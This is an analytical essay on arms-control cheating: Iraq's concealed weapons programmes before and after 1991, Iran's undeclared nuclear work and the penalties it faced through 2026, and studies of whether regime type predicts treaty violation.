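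## Iraq before and after the 1991 Gulf War

Foreign governments first underestimated Iraq's weapons programs and later overestimated them. In the 1980s Iraq belonged to the NPT and let IAEA inspectors visit its reactors, but few outsiders knew that it was also trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq gave up its banned weapons. But it lied so often about its past weapons programs that by 2003 few governments believed it had disarmed.

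### A bomb programme beside inspected reactors

Iraq's main nuclear research centre was at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. It housed a Soviet research reactor, and Iraq later acquired a French reactor complex known as Osirak. The reactors were under safeguards. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly 2025), a chapter of *The Art of Coercion*, Saddam Hussein ordered work on a nuclear weapons option after he came to power in 1979.

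In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and its prime minister, Menachem Begin, warned that future Israeli governments would do the same in similar circumstances. Saddam responded by expanding the programme and hiding it better. He told his scientists to avoid sensitive foreign help that could alert intelligence agencies. Iraq tried several ways to enrich uranium and got furthest with electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to sort the lighter uranium atoms that a bomb needs from the heavier ones. The method worked in January 1986. By 1987 Iraq had a group dedicated to building a bomb, based at Tuwaitha, where inspectors were checking the reactors.

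The inspectors missed all this because safeguards then covered little beyond what a government declared. An inspector could count the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha and correctly report that none was missing. The weapons work took place in undeclared buildings, which inspectors did not normally enter.

Intelligence agencies, which were free to look anywhere, did little better. Israel, which had been sabotaging Iraq's nuclear programme since the 1970s, first heard about the secret enrichment work in 1989. The United States learned how advanced the work was only after the war. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programmes, ordered a crash effort to build a bomb within six months. American bombing ended that effort, but Pauly cites two scholars of the programme who think Iraq would probably have acquired nuclear weapons in the 1990s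 if it had not invaded Kuwait.

### How inspectors found it

In April 1991 the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up all nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the IAEA would check the nuclear one. The resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the lifting of economic sanctions to its disarmament, as the Arms Control Association explains. The Security Council, several of whose members had just fought a war against Iraq, would decide when Iraq had done enough for sanctions to end.

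Saddam did not expect the inspections to last. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, writes in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that Saddam reasonably assumed the inspectors would make some visits and then certify that Iraq had no banned weapons, much as earlier IAEA inspectors had done. Because the old safeguards had been weak, he expected a cover-up to work.

Iraq's weapons scientists advised a full confession, because inspectors with free access were bound to find such large facilities. Kamel overruled them and ordered that Iraq declare only what it thought foreigners already knew. This account comes from *Cheaters Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2023), an Oxford lecture that draws on captured Iraqi records and the private papers of Iraqi officials and UN inspectors.

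The cover-up began to fail within weeks. A team led by the American inspector David Kay photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying away equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, then the head of the IAEA, went to Baghdad and offered Iraqi officials a way to save face by suggesting they might have misread the resolution. They told him there was no nuclear weapons programme, but admitted to one within days. That September, Iraqi guards tried to stop inspectors from leaving another site with documents about the weapons work.

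Inspectors also relied on Iraqi defectors, including one in 1991. Project Syndicate's *Inspecting Iraq* claims that the inspectors' successes came only after major defections and extensive follow-up work. That undervalues the inspectors, because Iraq could have denied a defector's story much more easily without their photographs of the trucks.

### Destroying weapons without witnesses

Iraq still had thousands of undeclared chemical weapons, and some biological weapons that outsiders did not know about. In 1991 it secretly destroyed them instead of handing them over. Iraqi teams burned some, blew up others and poured chemicals into the ground. They also destroyed most of the records that could have shown what they had done. Several officials later independently explained that they had feared an attack if they admitted to more weapons.

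The secret destruction removed the weapons but made it nearly impossible to prove that they were gone. The inspectors' method was a kind of bookkeeping, in which

weapons remaining = weapons made − weapons used − weapons destroyed.

Iraq needed reliable figures for the other three quantities to show that the remainder was zero. Suppose it had made 1,000 shells, fired 600 and destroyed 400, but could produce evidence of destroying only 300. The records would not show whether the other 100 had been destroyed or hidden.

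Iraq began to admit the secret destruction in 1992. By then the inspectors were telling Washington and London privately that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that the remaining work was mostly accounting. Yet Iraq kept hiding its past, mostly to keep its earlier lies from being exposed. At Rashdiya, which had housed its centrifuge laboratory, workers stripped the buildings, removed the topsoil and built a replica that would carry no traces of enriched uranium. Iraq also hid records of how it had used and destroyed Scud missile fuel, because they would have shown that it had made one of the fuel's ingredients itself.

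### The biological programme and Hussein Kamel

Iraq kept its biological weapons programme secret longer than its other weapons programmes. It hid part of the programme in a plant at al-Hakam that it presented as civilian. Such plants can be hard to tell from real civilian factories, though Braut-Hegghammer describes one key site that caught the inspectors' attention because it had high walls and a large portrait outside. Iraqi officials had more to fear from disclosing the biological programme than from most other disclosures, because it had close ties to the security services and had tested weapons on political prisoners. In private, the officials talked about the Nuremberg trials.

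In early 1995 UNSCOM presented concrete evidence of Iraq's biological weapons programme, and Saddam's advisers disagreed about how to respond. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, argued that Iraq had admitted to almost everything else and might as well admit to this. Kamel replied that a confession would make sanctions permanent. For four years Iraq had hidden its biological weapons within its figures for chemical weapons, so correcting the biological figures would reopen questions about the chemical ones. As a compromise, Iraq admitted in July that it had made large quantities of biological agents but implausibly denied putting any into weapons.

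On 7 August Kamel fled to Jordan after a feud within Saddam's family. He told UN inspectors and American intelligence officers about biological warheads for Scud missiles, the crash nuclear effort and a secret purchasing network in Europe. According to a Newsweek report summarised by Democracy Now! in 2003, he also said that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons after the war. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, was still citing Kamel as a source on Iraq's weapons shortly before the invasion.

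Saddam's government did not know how much Kamel would reveal, so it quickly made its own disclosures. Officials packed documents, computer disks and some centrifuge materials into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm, and hinted to inspectors that they should look there. This let Iraq blame him for the concealment. The CIA concluded in later reviews that the handover was a real attempt to come clean while saving face, and that major concealment had ended in 1995.

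At the time it had the opposite effect. The UN had not known about some of the weapons work, and the boxes proved that Iraq had been lying only weeks before. Sceptical governments concluded that Iraq confessed only when caught and was probably hiding more. The blog post *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* quotes Jafar D. Jafar, a leading Iraqi nuclear scientist, as recalling that "one cover-up led to another".

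### Why Iraq kept obstructing

After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for weapons for more than a year and found no stockpiles. Iraq had kept some factories that it could have converted to weapons production, but the group found no evidence that it had done so (Taipei Times, 2004). According to the group's report, published as the CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. Although Iraq had disarmed, it had spent much of the 1990s blocking inspectors, which prolonged the sanctions and helped bring about the war.

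Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed inspections because he feared for his life. The United States was supporting coup plots and uprisings against him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but a visit could also reveal how his guards protected him. Inspecting the Special Security Organization carried the same risk, because it both concealed weapons programmes and protected Saddam. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman note that almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved such sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and his advisers discuss whether a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime.

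*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) emphasises Iraq's earlier lies. The dilemma was that every new admission gave other governments another reason to keep the sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. Officials tried to escape by making partial confessions, such as the one in July 1995, but these made Iraq look more dishonest. Iraq still faced this dilemma in 2002, when it had to submit a new account of its programmes. Officials removed some historical information they had previously declared, because they worried that someone might interpret it as evidence of a violation.

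Saddam also struggled to control his staff. Before the war, senior officials spent hours pleading with subordinates to cooperate with the inspectors, and some still refused. A few people had hidden centrifuge designs and other documents in their homes and gardens because they hoped to sell them or expected the regime to fall. Some of Saddam's ministers did not believe him when he said that Iraq had no banned weapons. Foreign analysts who assumed that everyone obeyed a dictator's orders would have concluded that hiding documents was government policy.

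These explanations fit different parts of Iraq's behaviour. Fear of a coup explains the disputes over palaces, but not why Iraq hid records about missile fuel, which could not have helped an assassin. Iraq also feared admitting old lies, at least until 1995, so Coe and Vaynman go too far when they say that without the fear of a coup it would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. After Kamel's defection Iraq had fewer secrets to protect, but UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had hidden its weapons. According to the Washington Institute, Saddam's main security services had done much of the hiding, so the investigation brought inspectors closer to the people who guarded him.

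Pauly thinks both explanations understate the United States' role. In his view, Iraq stopped cooperating because it came to believe that nothing it did would end the sanctions. That belief was reasonable by March 1997, when Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, and the inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes.

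The Iraq Survey Group and other investigators also suggested that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had weapons. Pauly found no new evidence for this in the Iraqi records, and the idea is hard to reconcile with Iraq's repeated public claims that it had none. Saddam may not have realised how guilty Iraq looked. Duelfer writes in The Foreign Service Journal that Saddam felt the United States must already know the true state of his programmes.

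### Obstruction as evidence of cheating

American officials treated Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. That inference was correct in 1991, when Iraq was moving nuclear equipment by truck. In October 1991, the CIA concluded that Iraq was resisting mainly to preserve its future options, and Braut-Hegghammer finds that the agency never seriously revisited this judgement as Iraq's conduct changed. A CIA review from January 2006, released through the National Security Archive, faulted analysts for not considering how events looked to "a paranoid dictatorship".

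Obstructing inspectors is strong evidence of cheating only if compliant states rarely do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst puts the chance that a state is cheating at 50%, and that 95% of cheaters obstruct inspectors. If only 10% of compliant states would do the same, obstruction raises the chance of cheating to about 90%. If 80% of compliant states in the same position would, it raises the chance to only about 54%. Iraq after 1995 was closer to the second case, because it had reasons to keep inspectors out even if it had nothing to hide.

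Analysts can learn more from what a government obstructs than from the fact that it obstructs. Refusing inspectors access to a remote warehouse is stronger evidence of cheating than refusing them access to a president's bedroom, which most governments would do anyway. Physical evidence is better than either. The trucks that Kay photographed in 1991 had no innocent explanation, whereas by 2003 the case against Iraq rested largely on missing records and the country's reputation.

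A state that has cheated may also be unable to prove that it has stopped. The Soviet Union and the United States avoided this problem by destroying their INF missiles in front of each other's inspectors. Iraq had destroyed its weapons without inspectors present, so even complete honesty in 2003 could not have recovered all the missing figures. Blix thought Iraq's late proposals could have settled the main questions within months, though not with certainty. By then Iraqi officials believed war was coming whatever they did. An agreement that punishes late confessions as harshly as continued lying gives a former cheat little reason to confess.

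### The five conditions before and after 1991

There is strong evidence that Saddam saw high military value in nuclear weapons before 1991. In 1978, a year before he ordered the weapons work, he said publicly that Arabs should have the capability to build a bomb. He also complained in a meeting that Israel's nuclear monopoly let it dictate to Arab states. Iraq's lawful civilian research programme provided cover, trained scientists and a place for them to work. But the enrichment programme stayed secret mainly because inspectors did not look in undeclared buildings. Exposure by a journalist or member of parliament, as happened in Weimar Germany, was unlikely in Iraq's closed political system.

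Iraq was unlikely to be caught, but it could not count on a light penalty if it was. Israel had already bombed one reactor and promised to do it again, yet Saddam went ahead with his nuclear program. As Coe and Vaynman's model would predict, the threat of a severe penalty did little to deter him because he thought he could avoid detection.

After 1991, military value, civilian cover and the closed political system changed much less than the other two conditions. Saddam believed that weapons of mass destruction had saved him twice, once against Iran and once when American troops stopped short of Baghdad, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD*. Iraq still had civilian factories it could convert, and Saddam was still a dictator. But inspectors could now go almost anywhere, and being caught could mean another war. Iraq gave up its stockpiles, and when scientists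 proposed new weapons projects in the early 2000s, officials told them not to proceed because the projects would violate UN resolutions.

This comparison is good evidence that detection and penalties matter, because the same dictator ruled Iraq before and after the war. But it can't show which mattered more, since both increased at the same time. The war had also wrecked Iraq's nuclear plants, and sanctions had left it with less money to rebuild them.

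Iraq continued only the violations that it expected to go unpunished or to be punished lightly. It lied about past events and built missiles that exceeded the range limit by about 30 kilometres. Duelfer writes that when Saddam delayed inspectors at a site, he expected nothing worse than continued sanctions and very limited military strikes. When Saddam faced the threat of invasion in late 2002, he let the inspectors back in. Pauly acknowledges that his theory cannot explain this decision, because Saddam still had no assurance that cooperation would be rewarded.

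Duress does not fully explain Iraq's cheating, because Iraq's most dangerous violation was of the NPT, which it had joined without losing a war. The victors did impose Resolution 687 on Iraq after defeating it, much as the Allies had imposed Versailles on Germany, and this probably added to Iraq's resentment of the inspectors.

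## Iran's undeclared nuclear work

In the 1990s, while UN inspectors were dismantling Iraq's nuclear programme, Iran was doing secret nuclear work. Iran had belonged to the NPT since 1970 and had been under a safeguards agreement since 1974. It seems to have stopped most of its weapons research in 2003, and nobody has shown that it ever built a bomb. Other governments still imposed years of sanctions on it, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

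### What the IAEA has established

The fullest official account is the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2025). Its findings about uranium are based largely on the agency's own samples, while its findings about explosives depend more on photographs, satellite images and information from third parties.

Between 1995 and 2000, Iran secretly turned imported uranium into metal at its Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories, and it did not declare these experiments until 2003. The IAEA concluded that about 10 kilograms of the metal reached Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran where an institute did research for the defence ministry. Iran made neutron sources there, small devices that start the chain reaction in a bomb. It built them into scaled-down implosion systems, which use explosives to compress a bomb's core, and set these systems off on 15 February and 3 July 2003.

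That year Iran also carried out four explosive tests of full-scale hemispherical implosion systems at Marivan, near Abadeh. It was preparing to detect neutrons in later tests, but the IAEA does not know whether those took place. A third site, Varamin, was a pilot plant that processed uranium ore from 1999 to 2003. It may also have made small amounts of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich.

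Iran emptied Varamin in late 2003 and early 2004. It eventually moved the equipment to Turquzabad, a storage site in Tehran where it kept material from the old programme between 2009 and 2018. Iran then probably removed some containers intact, and the IAEA does not know where they went. When inspectors took samples at the site in February 2019, they found particles that matched the laboratory's uranium. They also found particles enriched to as much as 18%, whose origin the IAEA has not determined.

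The IAEA also found that some of the laboratory's uranium was missing. The imported uranium contained a known trace of the isotope uranium-236, which let inspectors identify it. In 2022 Iran dissolved 302.7 kilograms of metal and waste from the experiments in a tank at another plant, and inspectors measured how diluted the uranium-236 was. To use invented numbers, if the tank held 100 kilograms of uranium with 80% of the expected share of uranium-236, then 80 kilograms came from the laboratory and 20 from somewhere else.

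Using this method, the IAEA found that the laboratory's waste held less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003. The waste had been under IAEA seal ever since, so the error was in the original declaration. Iran said the tank had already contained an unknown amount of uranium. That would explain the extra uranium in the tank but not the shortfall in the waste.

In June 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that the sites had been part of "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s. In its May report, the agency said it had no credible sign that such a programme was continuing.

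### What intelligence services claim and Iran denies

American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that this was a weapons programme and that Iran had halted it in autumn 2003, though the IAEA did not call it one. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) identifies it as the Amad Plan, a crash effort to build nuclear weapons, and says that weapons work continued after 2003 in a smaller and better hidden form.

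Much of what outsiders know about the Amad Plan comes from an archive of Iranian documents that Israel took in 2018. Israel is not a neutral source, but the IAEA's visits and samples support part of its account. They do not confirm that weapons work continued after 2003.

Iran denies having hidden anything at these sites. It told the IAEA that Turquzabad was a scrapyard, that Varamin had made sodium sulphate, and that a bunker at Marivan had sheltered bomb disposal crews. In May 2025 it alleged that a secret network of Iranians and foreigners had planted uranium at Varamin and Turquzabad. Inspectors had earlier asked whether the many security cameras at Turquzabad had recorded any sabotage. Iran replied that it had installed the cameras only after the site became public in September 2018, but photographs, including some in Iranian media, showed them in place before then.

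Iran also demolished buildings or removed material at all four sites. Demolition at Marivan began immediately after the IAEA told Iran what it had found in samples from Turquzabad. That timing is hard to explain innocently, although a government with nothing to hide might also demolish old buildings.

Iran's legal argument is better than its explanations. In its formal reply, *Note explicative concernant le rapport du Directeur général* (June 2025), Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA argues that the lack of evidence of diversion to military use confirms that the programme is peaceful. Iran's state-run Press TV makes a similar point in *Iran says latest IAEA report attests to peaceful nature* (2025), saying that the agency accused Iran only of failing to report activities.

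The distinction matters because the NPT's ban on making weapons is separate from its requirement that states accept safeguards. A government can correct a reporting failure with a late declaration, as Iran did with its metal experiments, but admitting to a weapons programme would concede that it had joined the treaty in bad faith. The treaty also does not define how much preparatory research counts as making a weapon.

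On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material, but it did not accuse Iran of building weapons. Iran's failure to answer the IAEA's questions weakens its argument, because it is part of the reason the agency cannot tell whether the missing uranium has left peaceful use. Implosion tests and neutron sources are also much harder to reconcile with a peaceful programme than late paperwork is.

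### How far the civilian programme gave cover

Enrichment was the easiest part of the work for Iran to present as civilian, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. Enrichment is legal under safeguards, and before 2003 Iran did not have to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran could therefore begin building its enrichment plant at Natanz in secret without breaking that rule.

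In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, which required it to report a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. It did not tell the IAEA about a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, until September 2009. Inspectors visited the next month and found construction well advanced. Iran was plainly late under the new rule, though it might still have had time to declare Fordow under the old one.

The IAEA treats Fordow as a breach of this rule. Albright and colleagues also say that Iran designed it under the Amad Plan to turn low-enriched uranium from Natanz into weapons-grade uranium. If they are right, Iran used its civilian programme to supply a secret military plant, then moved the plant into the civilian programme after others found it.

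Iran had much less civilian cover for its weapons research. Uranium metal made at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories could plausibly have been for research, but a power programme has no use for an implosion system. Iran kept its weapons design work secret and later demolished sites to hide it. Its cover was better for making bomb material, which needs large plants, than for designing the bomb, which needs only small sites.

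### How the secrets came out

Iran had some reason to expect that inspectors would miss its hidden work. In 1992, after press reports of undeclared facilities, Iran let the IAEA visit every site the agency chose. The IAEA reported that everything it had seen was consistent with peaceful use, according to Treverton's *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013).

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exiled opposition group, publicly named two undisclosed sites, the enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. Some reactors use heavy water, which can help a state produce plutonium. In March 2003 an American research group identified two large underground halls at Natanz in commercial satellite images. In June 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and the places where it had stored and processed that material.

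Other governments may already have known about Natanz, since their satellites could have seen so large a building site before 2002. This evidence is only indirect, because an analyst who sees construction may not know what it is for. Either way, the NCRI's announcement made it much harder for governments to deal with the matter privately. Western intelligence services found Fordow without such an announcement, according to Albright and colleagues, and the site's public exposure in 2009 forced Iran to put it under safeguards.

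The archive reached the IAEA after the agency had stopped investigating Iran's past work. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency paused its investigation in 2015, when Iran and six other countries reached a nuclear deal, and began a new investigation in 2019. By then Iran had stored the remains of the old programme for about nine years without inspectors finding them.

### Why Iran stopped its weapons research

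There is little evidence of why Iran first wanted a bomb. A 1974 American estimate was that the shah, then a US ally, would seek one if other countries did. Rumours of a new effort appeared in the mid-1980s, during Iran's war with Iraq. This suggests that fear of other states mattered under two very different Iranian governments.

In their November 2007 estimate, excerpted in World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran's Nuclear Weapons*, American intelligence agencies attributed Iran's halt mainly to the scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure of its undeclared work. They concluded that Iran followed a "cost-benefit approach" rather than rushing to a weapon regardless of the consequences. They also judged, with moderate to high confidence, that Iran was at least keeping open the option of building one.

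This supports the view that detection and penalties can change a government's mind, but the agencies were inferring the motive. The halt also came about six months after the United States invaded Iraq. Iranian leaders may have feared that they would be invaded next, which could be part of the pressure the agencies described. Or they may have felt less need for a bomb once Saddam had fallen, which is a different explanation.

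The halt may also have been less complete than the estimate suggested. The agencies counted secret enrichment as part of the weapons programme they said Iran had halted. If Albright and colleagues are right that the Fordow project continued in secret after 2003, Iran stopped designing the weapon but kept working on a way to make enriched uranium, its hardest ingredient to produce. But Treverton says that the estimate's main conclusion held up and that senior officials repeated it until early 2012.

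American analysts took almost four years to recognise the halt. In 2005 they had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). They reached much the same conclusion in a June 2007 draft, but new intelligence then changed their minds. Iran had gained little credit for stopping the work because it denied ever having done it. Iraq had faced a similar problem after it secretly destroyed its weapons.

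### The penalties up to November 2026

More than four years passed between the NCRI's announcement and the first UN sanctions. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. The IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006, as Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* recounts. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol that month. The Security Council told Iran to stop enriching uranium and, in December, imposed sanctions.

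The 2015 deal gave Iran sanctions relief in exchange for limits on its nuclear programme, including a 3.67% cap on uranium enrichment. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran kept applying the Additional Protocol until February 2021 and later removed the monitoring equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. It also became the only state without nuclear weapons to enrich uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% needed for weapons. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of this uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

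The IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025 but put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site, according to DW. The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States soon joined in. UN sanctions returned that September through a procedure in the 2015 deal that Russia and China could not veto. Iran had just agreed with the IAEA on how to resume inspections at the damaged sites, but it cancelled that agreement in November after another critical board resolution (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

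On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This started a longer war, in which they again struck nuclear sites. On 9 September the IAEA board finally voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any further action by the Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calls the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

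The bombing damaged the enrichment plants and left inspectors knowing much less. Since June 2025 they have visited only the Bushehr power station. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the IAEA said in November 2026 it could not rule out that declared material had been diverted. The agency also does not know exactly where an enrichment plant at Isfahan is, though Iran declared the plant just before the first strikes, according to Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

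Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites. On 15 November a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to them until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. He said the agency probably wanted to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). This is an extreme case of the transparency-security trade-off, so the refusal is only weak evidence that Iran is hiding uranium.

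### What another government might learn

Iran's early experience could somewhat encourage a government tempted to cheat. After its undeclared work was exposed, Iran had years to negotiate and build before it faced UN sanctions, and almost 23 years before a large military attack on its nuclear sites. But the sanctions and the attack eventually did it great harm, and as far as is known, it has no bomb. A government with less determined enemies might expect a lighter penalty.

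Iran benefited for a time from stopping short of a weapon. It could defend its enrichment as legal, and the 2007 estimate weakened the American campaign for sanctions even though enrichment had continued. Meanwhile, Iran moved closer to being able to build a bomb. Albright and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that Fordow could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon within days. In Coe and Vaynman's model, faster arming requires better detection, so a state with such a plant may alarm its rivals even if it is honest.

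Israel and the United States attacked Iran even though the IAEA had no credible sign that Iran's old structured programme had continued. Another government might conclude that stopping just short of a bomb is more dangerous than either staying far from one or finishing it quickly. North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons without suffering a comparable attack, though its other means of retaliation may also have deterred one.

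When the United States left the 2015 deal, Iran lost much of what it had been promised, even though it was still applying the Additional Protocol. Another government might therefore doubt that compliance will bring lasting rewards. In the model, a reward that a rival may soon withdraw does less to deter cheating. But the American exit cannot explain the work that Iran hid before 2003.

Iran has not left the NPT. On 12 November 2026 its Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, said that reviewing a possible withdrawal was an "unavoidable necessity", according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). The week before, the head of Iran's National Security Council had said that Iran had not decided to change its nuclear doctrine. By staying, Iran can keep inspectors out of the damaged sites while still promising to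 resume its obligations later. Leaving would be lawful, and Iran would keep the knowledge of uranium enrichment it gained as a member, but withdrawal would look like a decision to build a bomb and could bring another attack.

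## Does the type of government predict cheating?

Iran, Iraq and the Soviet Union all cheated under authoritarian governments, and many writers on arms control think this is typical. Dodge (2026) argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that the United States follows treaties to the letter while its adversaries ignore them whenever they become inconvenient. Keith Payne, who co-founded the research institute that published her paper, writes in its foreword that authoritarian states hostile to the West "typically violate" such restrictions.

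Most of the rivals in Dodge's Cold War and later examples were both authoritarian and hostile, so these examples cannot show which trait mattered. The United States also complied less perfectly than she suggests; for example, it concealed missile silos after SALT I. The usual counterexample is Weimar Germany, which even the Hoover Institution survey labels a democracy. A few examples on either side are not enough to establish whether the type of government predicts cheating.

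### Cheating inside a treaty and staying outside it

A government that wants nuclear weapons can join the NPT and build them in secret, or it can stay out of the treaty and build them without violating it. *Disaggregating Noncompliance* (Fuhrmann and Berejikian 2012) calls the first choice predation and the second abstention. By these definitions, Iraq chose predation, while India and Israel chose abstention.

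Fuhrmann and Berejikian studied all countries that had active nuclear weapons programmes between 1968 and 2004. They expected the democracies among them to stay out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty more often, because more people at home can object if a democratic leader makes a dishonest commitment. After controlling for the reasons states seek nuclear weapons, they found that governments whose leaders faced stronger constraints were less likely to join the treaty and cheat. Having an electoral mandate made no apparent difference. Weimar Germany fits this result, since its voters chose a parliament that had little control over the army.

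Every country in the study was already seeking nuclear weapons, so the study does not show that democracies avoid them. Suppose, for illustration, that ten out of 100 democracies and ten out of 100 dictatorships start weapons programmes. If eight of those ten democracies stay outside the treaty but only three of the ten dictatorships do, the treaty will have two democratic violators and seven dictatorial ones. Dictatorships would commit most of the violations even though both groups sought the bomb equally often. A neighbouring country would have as much reason to worry about one group as the other, although it would at least know that the countries outside the treaty had accepted no limit.

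Pressure from allies may explain part of the pattern. Kaplow's *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union urged their client states to join the NPT in its early years. South Korea and Taiwan, both dictatorships at the time, relied on American protection and could not easily refuse. Such a state might become a predator because its patron had made it too hard to stay out of the treaty, and statistical controls may not fully capture that pressure.

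A state can also turn to predation after signing an agreement honestly. Iran joined the NPT under the shah, but the secret work that the IAEA has documented took place under the government that overthrew him.

### Which governments seek nuclear weapons

Most studies of whether democracies seek nuclear weapons less often than dictatorships have found little difference. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012) reviews this research. Singh and Way (2004) found that neither democracy nor a move towards it clearly affected whether a country explored or pursued the bomb, and Jo and Gartzke (2007) and Horowitz (2010) reached similar conclusions. Kroenig (2009), however, found that democracies were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, possibly because such weapons are often popular with voters.

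Way and Weeks think these studies missed an effect because they treated all dictatorships alike. In some dictatorships, a ruling party or a group of officers can remove the leader, as the Soviet Communist Party removed Nikita Khrushchev. In a personalist dictatorship, one person dominates the party, the army and the security forces. Way and Weeks identified these regimes up to 1999 with eight questions, including whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether senior officials owed their jobs to his favour.

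They expected personalist dictators to want nuclear weapons more than other leaders do. A dictator who fears a coup often weakens his own army, as Saddam Hussein did by restricting communication among senior officers. Nuclear weapons could protect him from invasion without strengthening generals who might overthrow him. He also has fewer colleagues who can refuse to fund a weapons programme or make him abandon it when other countries impose sanctions.

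Way and Weeks tested this on data from 1946 to 2009. Researchers disagree about which efforts count as weapons programmes, so Way and Weeks used two sets of dates. One set, from Singh and Way, includes programmes in Egypt and Libya. The other, from Jo and Gartzke, leaves those out but includes programmes in Sweden and Yugoslavia.

| Result | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
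| Share of years in which personalist dictatorships sought nuclear weapons | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| Share of years in which other governments did | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds for personalist dictatorships relative to other governments, after controls | 4.95 times | 6.11 times |

The last row comes from a model that leaves out the smallest economies. It controls for the number of neighbouring countries, material and military resources, and income per person.

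Long, unsuccessful programmes could inflate these figures. Libya sought a bomb from 1970 to 2003, by Singh and Way's dates, but never built one. Way and Weeks therefore also examined when programmes began. In their first model of this kind, a personalist dictatorship was about two and a half times as likely as another government to start a programme in a given year. But the data contained only 15 or 17 starts, depending on which dates were used, and some results were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

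Way and Weeks go too far when they call the older view that regime type matters little "wildly off the mark", because their results do not show that democracies seek nuclear weapons less often than dictatorships run by a party or an army. Their theory also doesn't explain every violator. They classify the Soviet Union as personalist under Stalin but not under Khrushchev, and by the same standard it was probably not personalist under Brezhnev, when it expanded its biological weapons programme and approved the Krasnoyarsk radar.

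### Which governments break treaties they have joined

Kaplow examines only NPT members, from 1968 to 2010, and leaves out the five states the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. He counts a member as violating the treaty in any year when it had a nuclear weapons programme. His measure of democracy runs from −10 for a strong autocracy to 10 for a strong democracy. In his statistical model, more democratic members had lower odds of violation (coefficient −0.537, standard error 0.175).

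Each additional point on the scale therefore multiplies the odds of violation by e^−0.537, or about 0.58. A member ten points more democratic than an otherwise similar one would have about one two-hundredth of the other's odds. This effect is too large to take literally, because a model can produce an extreme estimate when the violators are so few and so alike. Kaplow counts 16 states with active programmes since 1968, of which nine belonged to the NPT for at least part of that time: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania, South Korea, Syria, Taiwan and Yugoslavia. None was a democracy when it broke the treaty.

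Kaplow's result is compatible with the earlier studies, which also covered countries outside the NPT. If democracies that want nuclear weapons mostly refuse to join, democracy will predict compliance among members without predicting which countries want them. Dictatorship is still a poor predictor of whether a particular member will cheat, because most authoritarian members have never been found to have a weapons programme.

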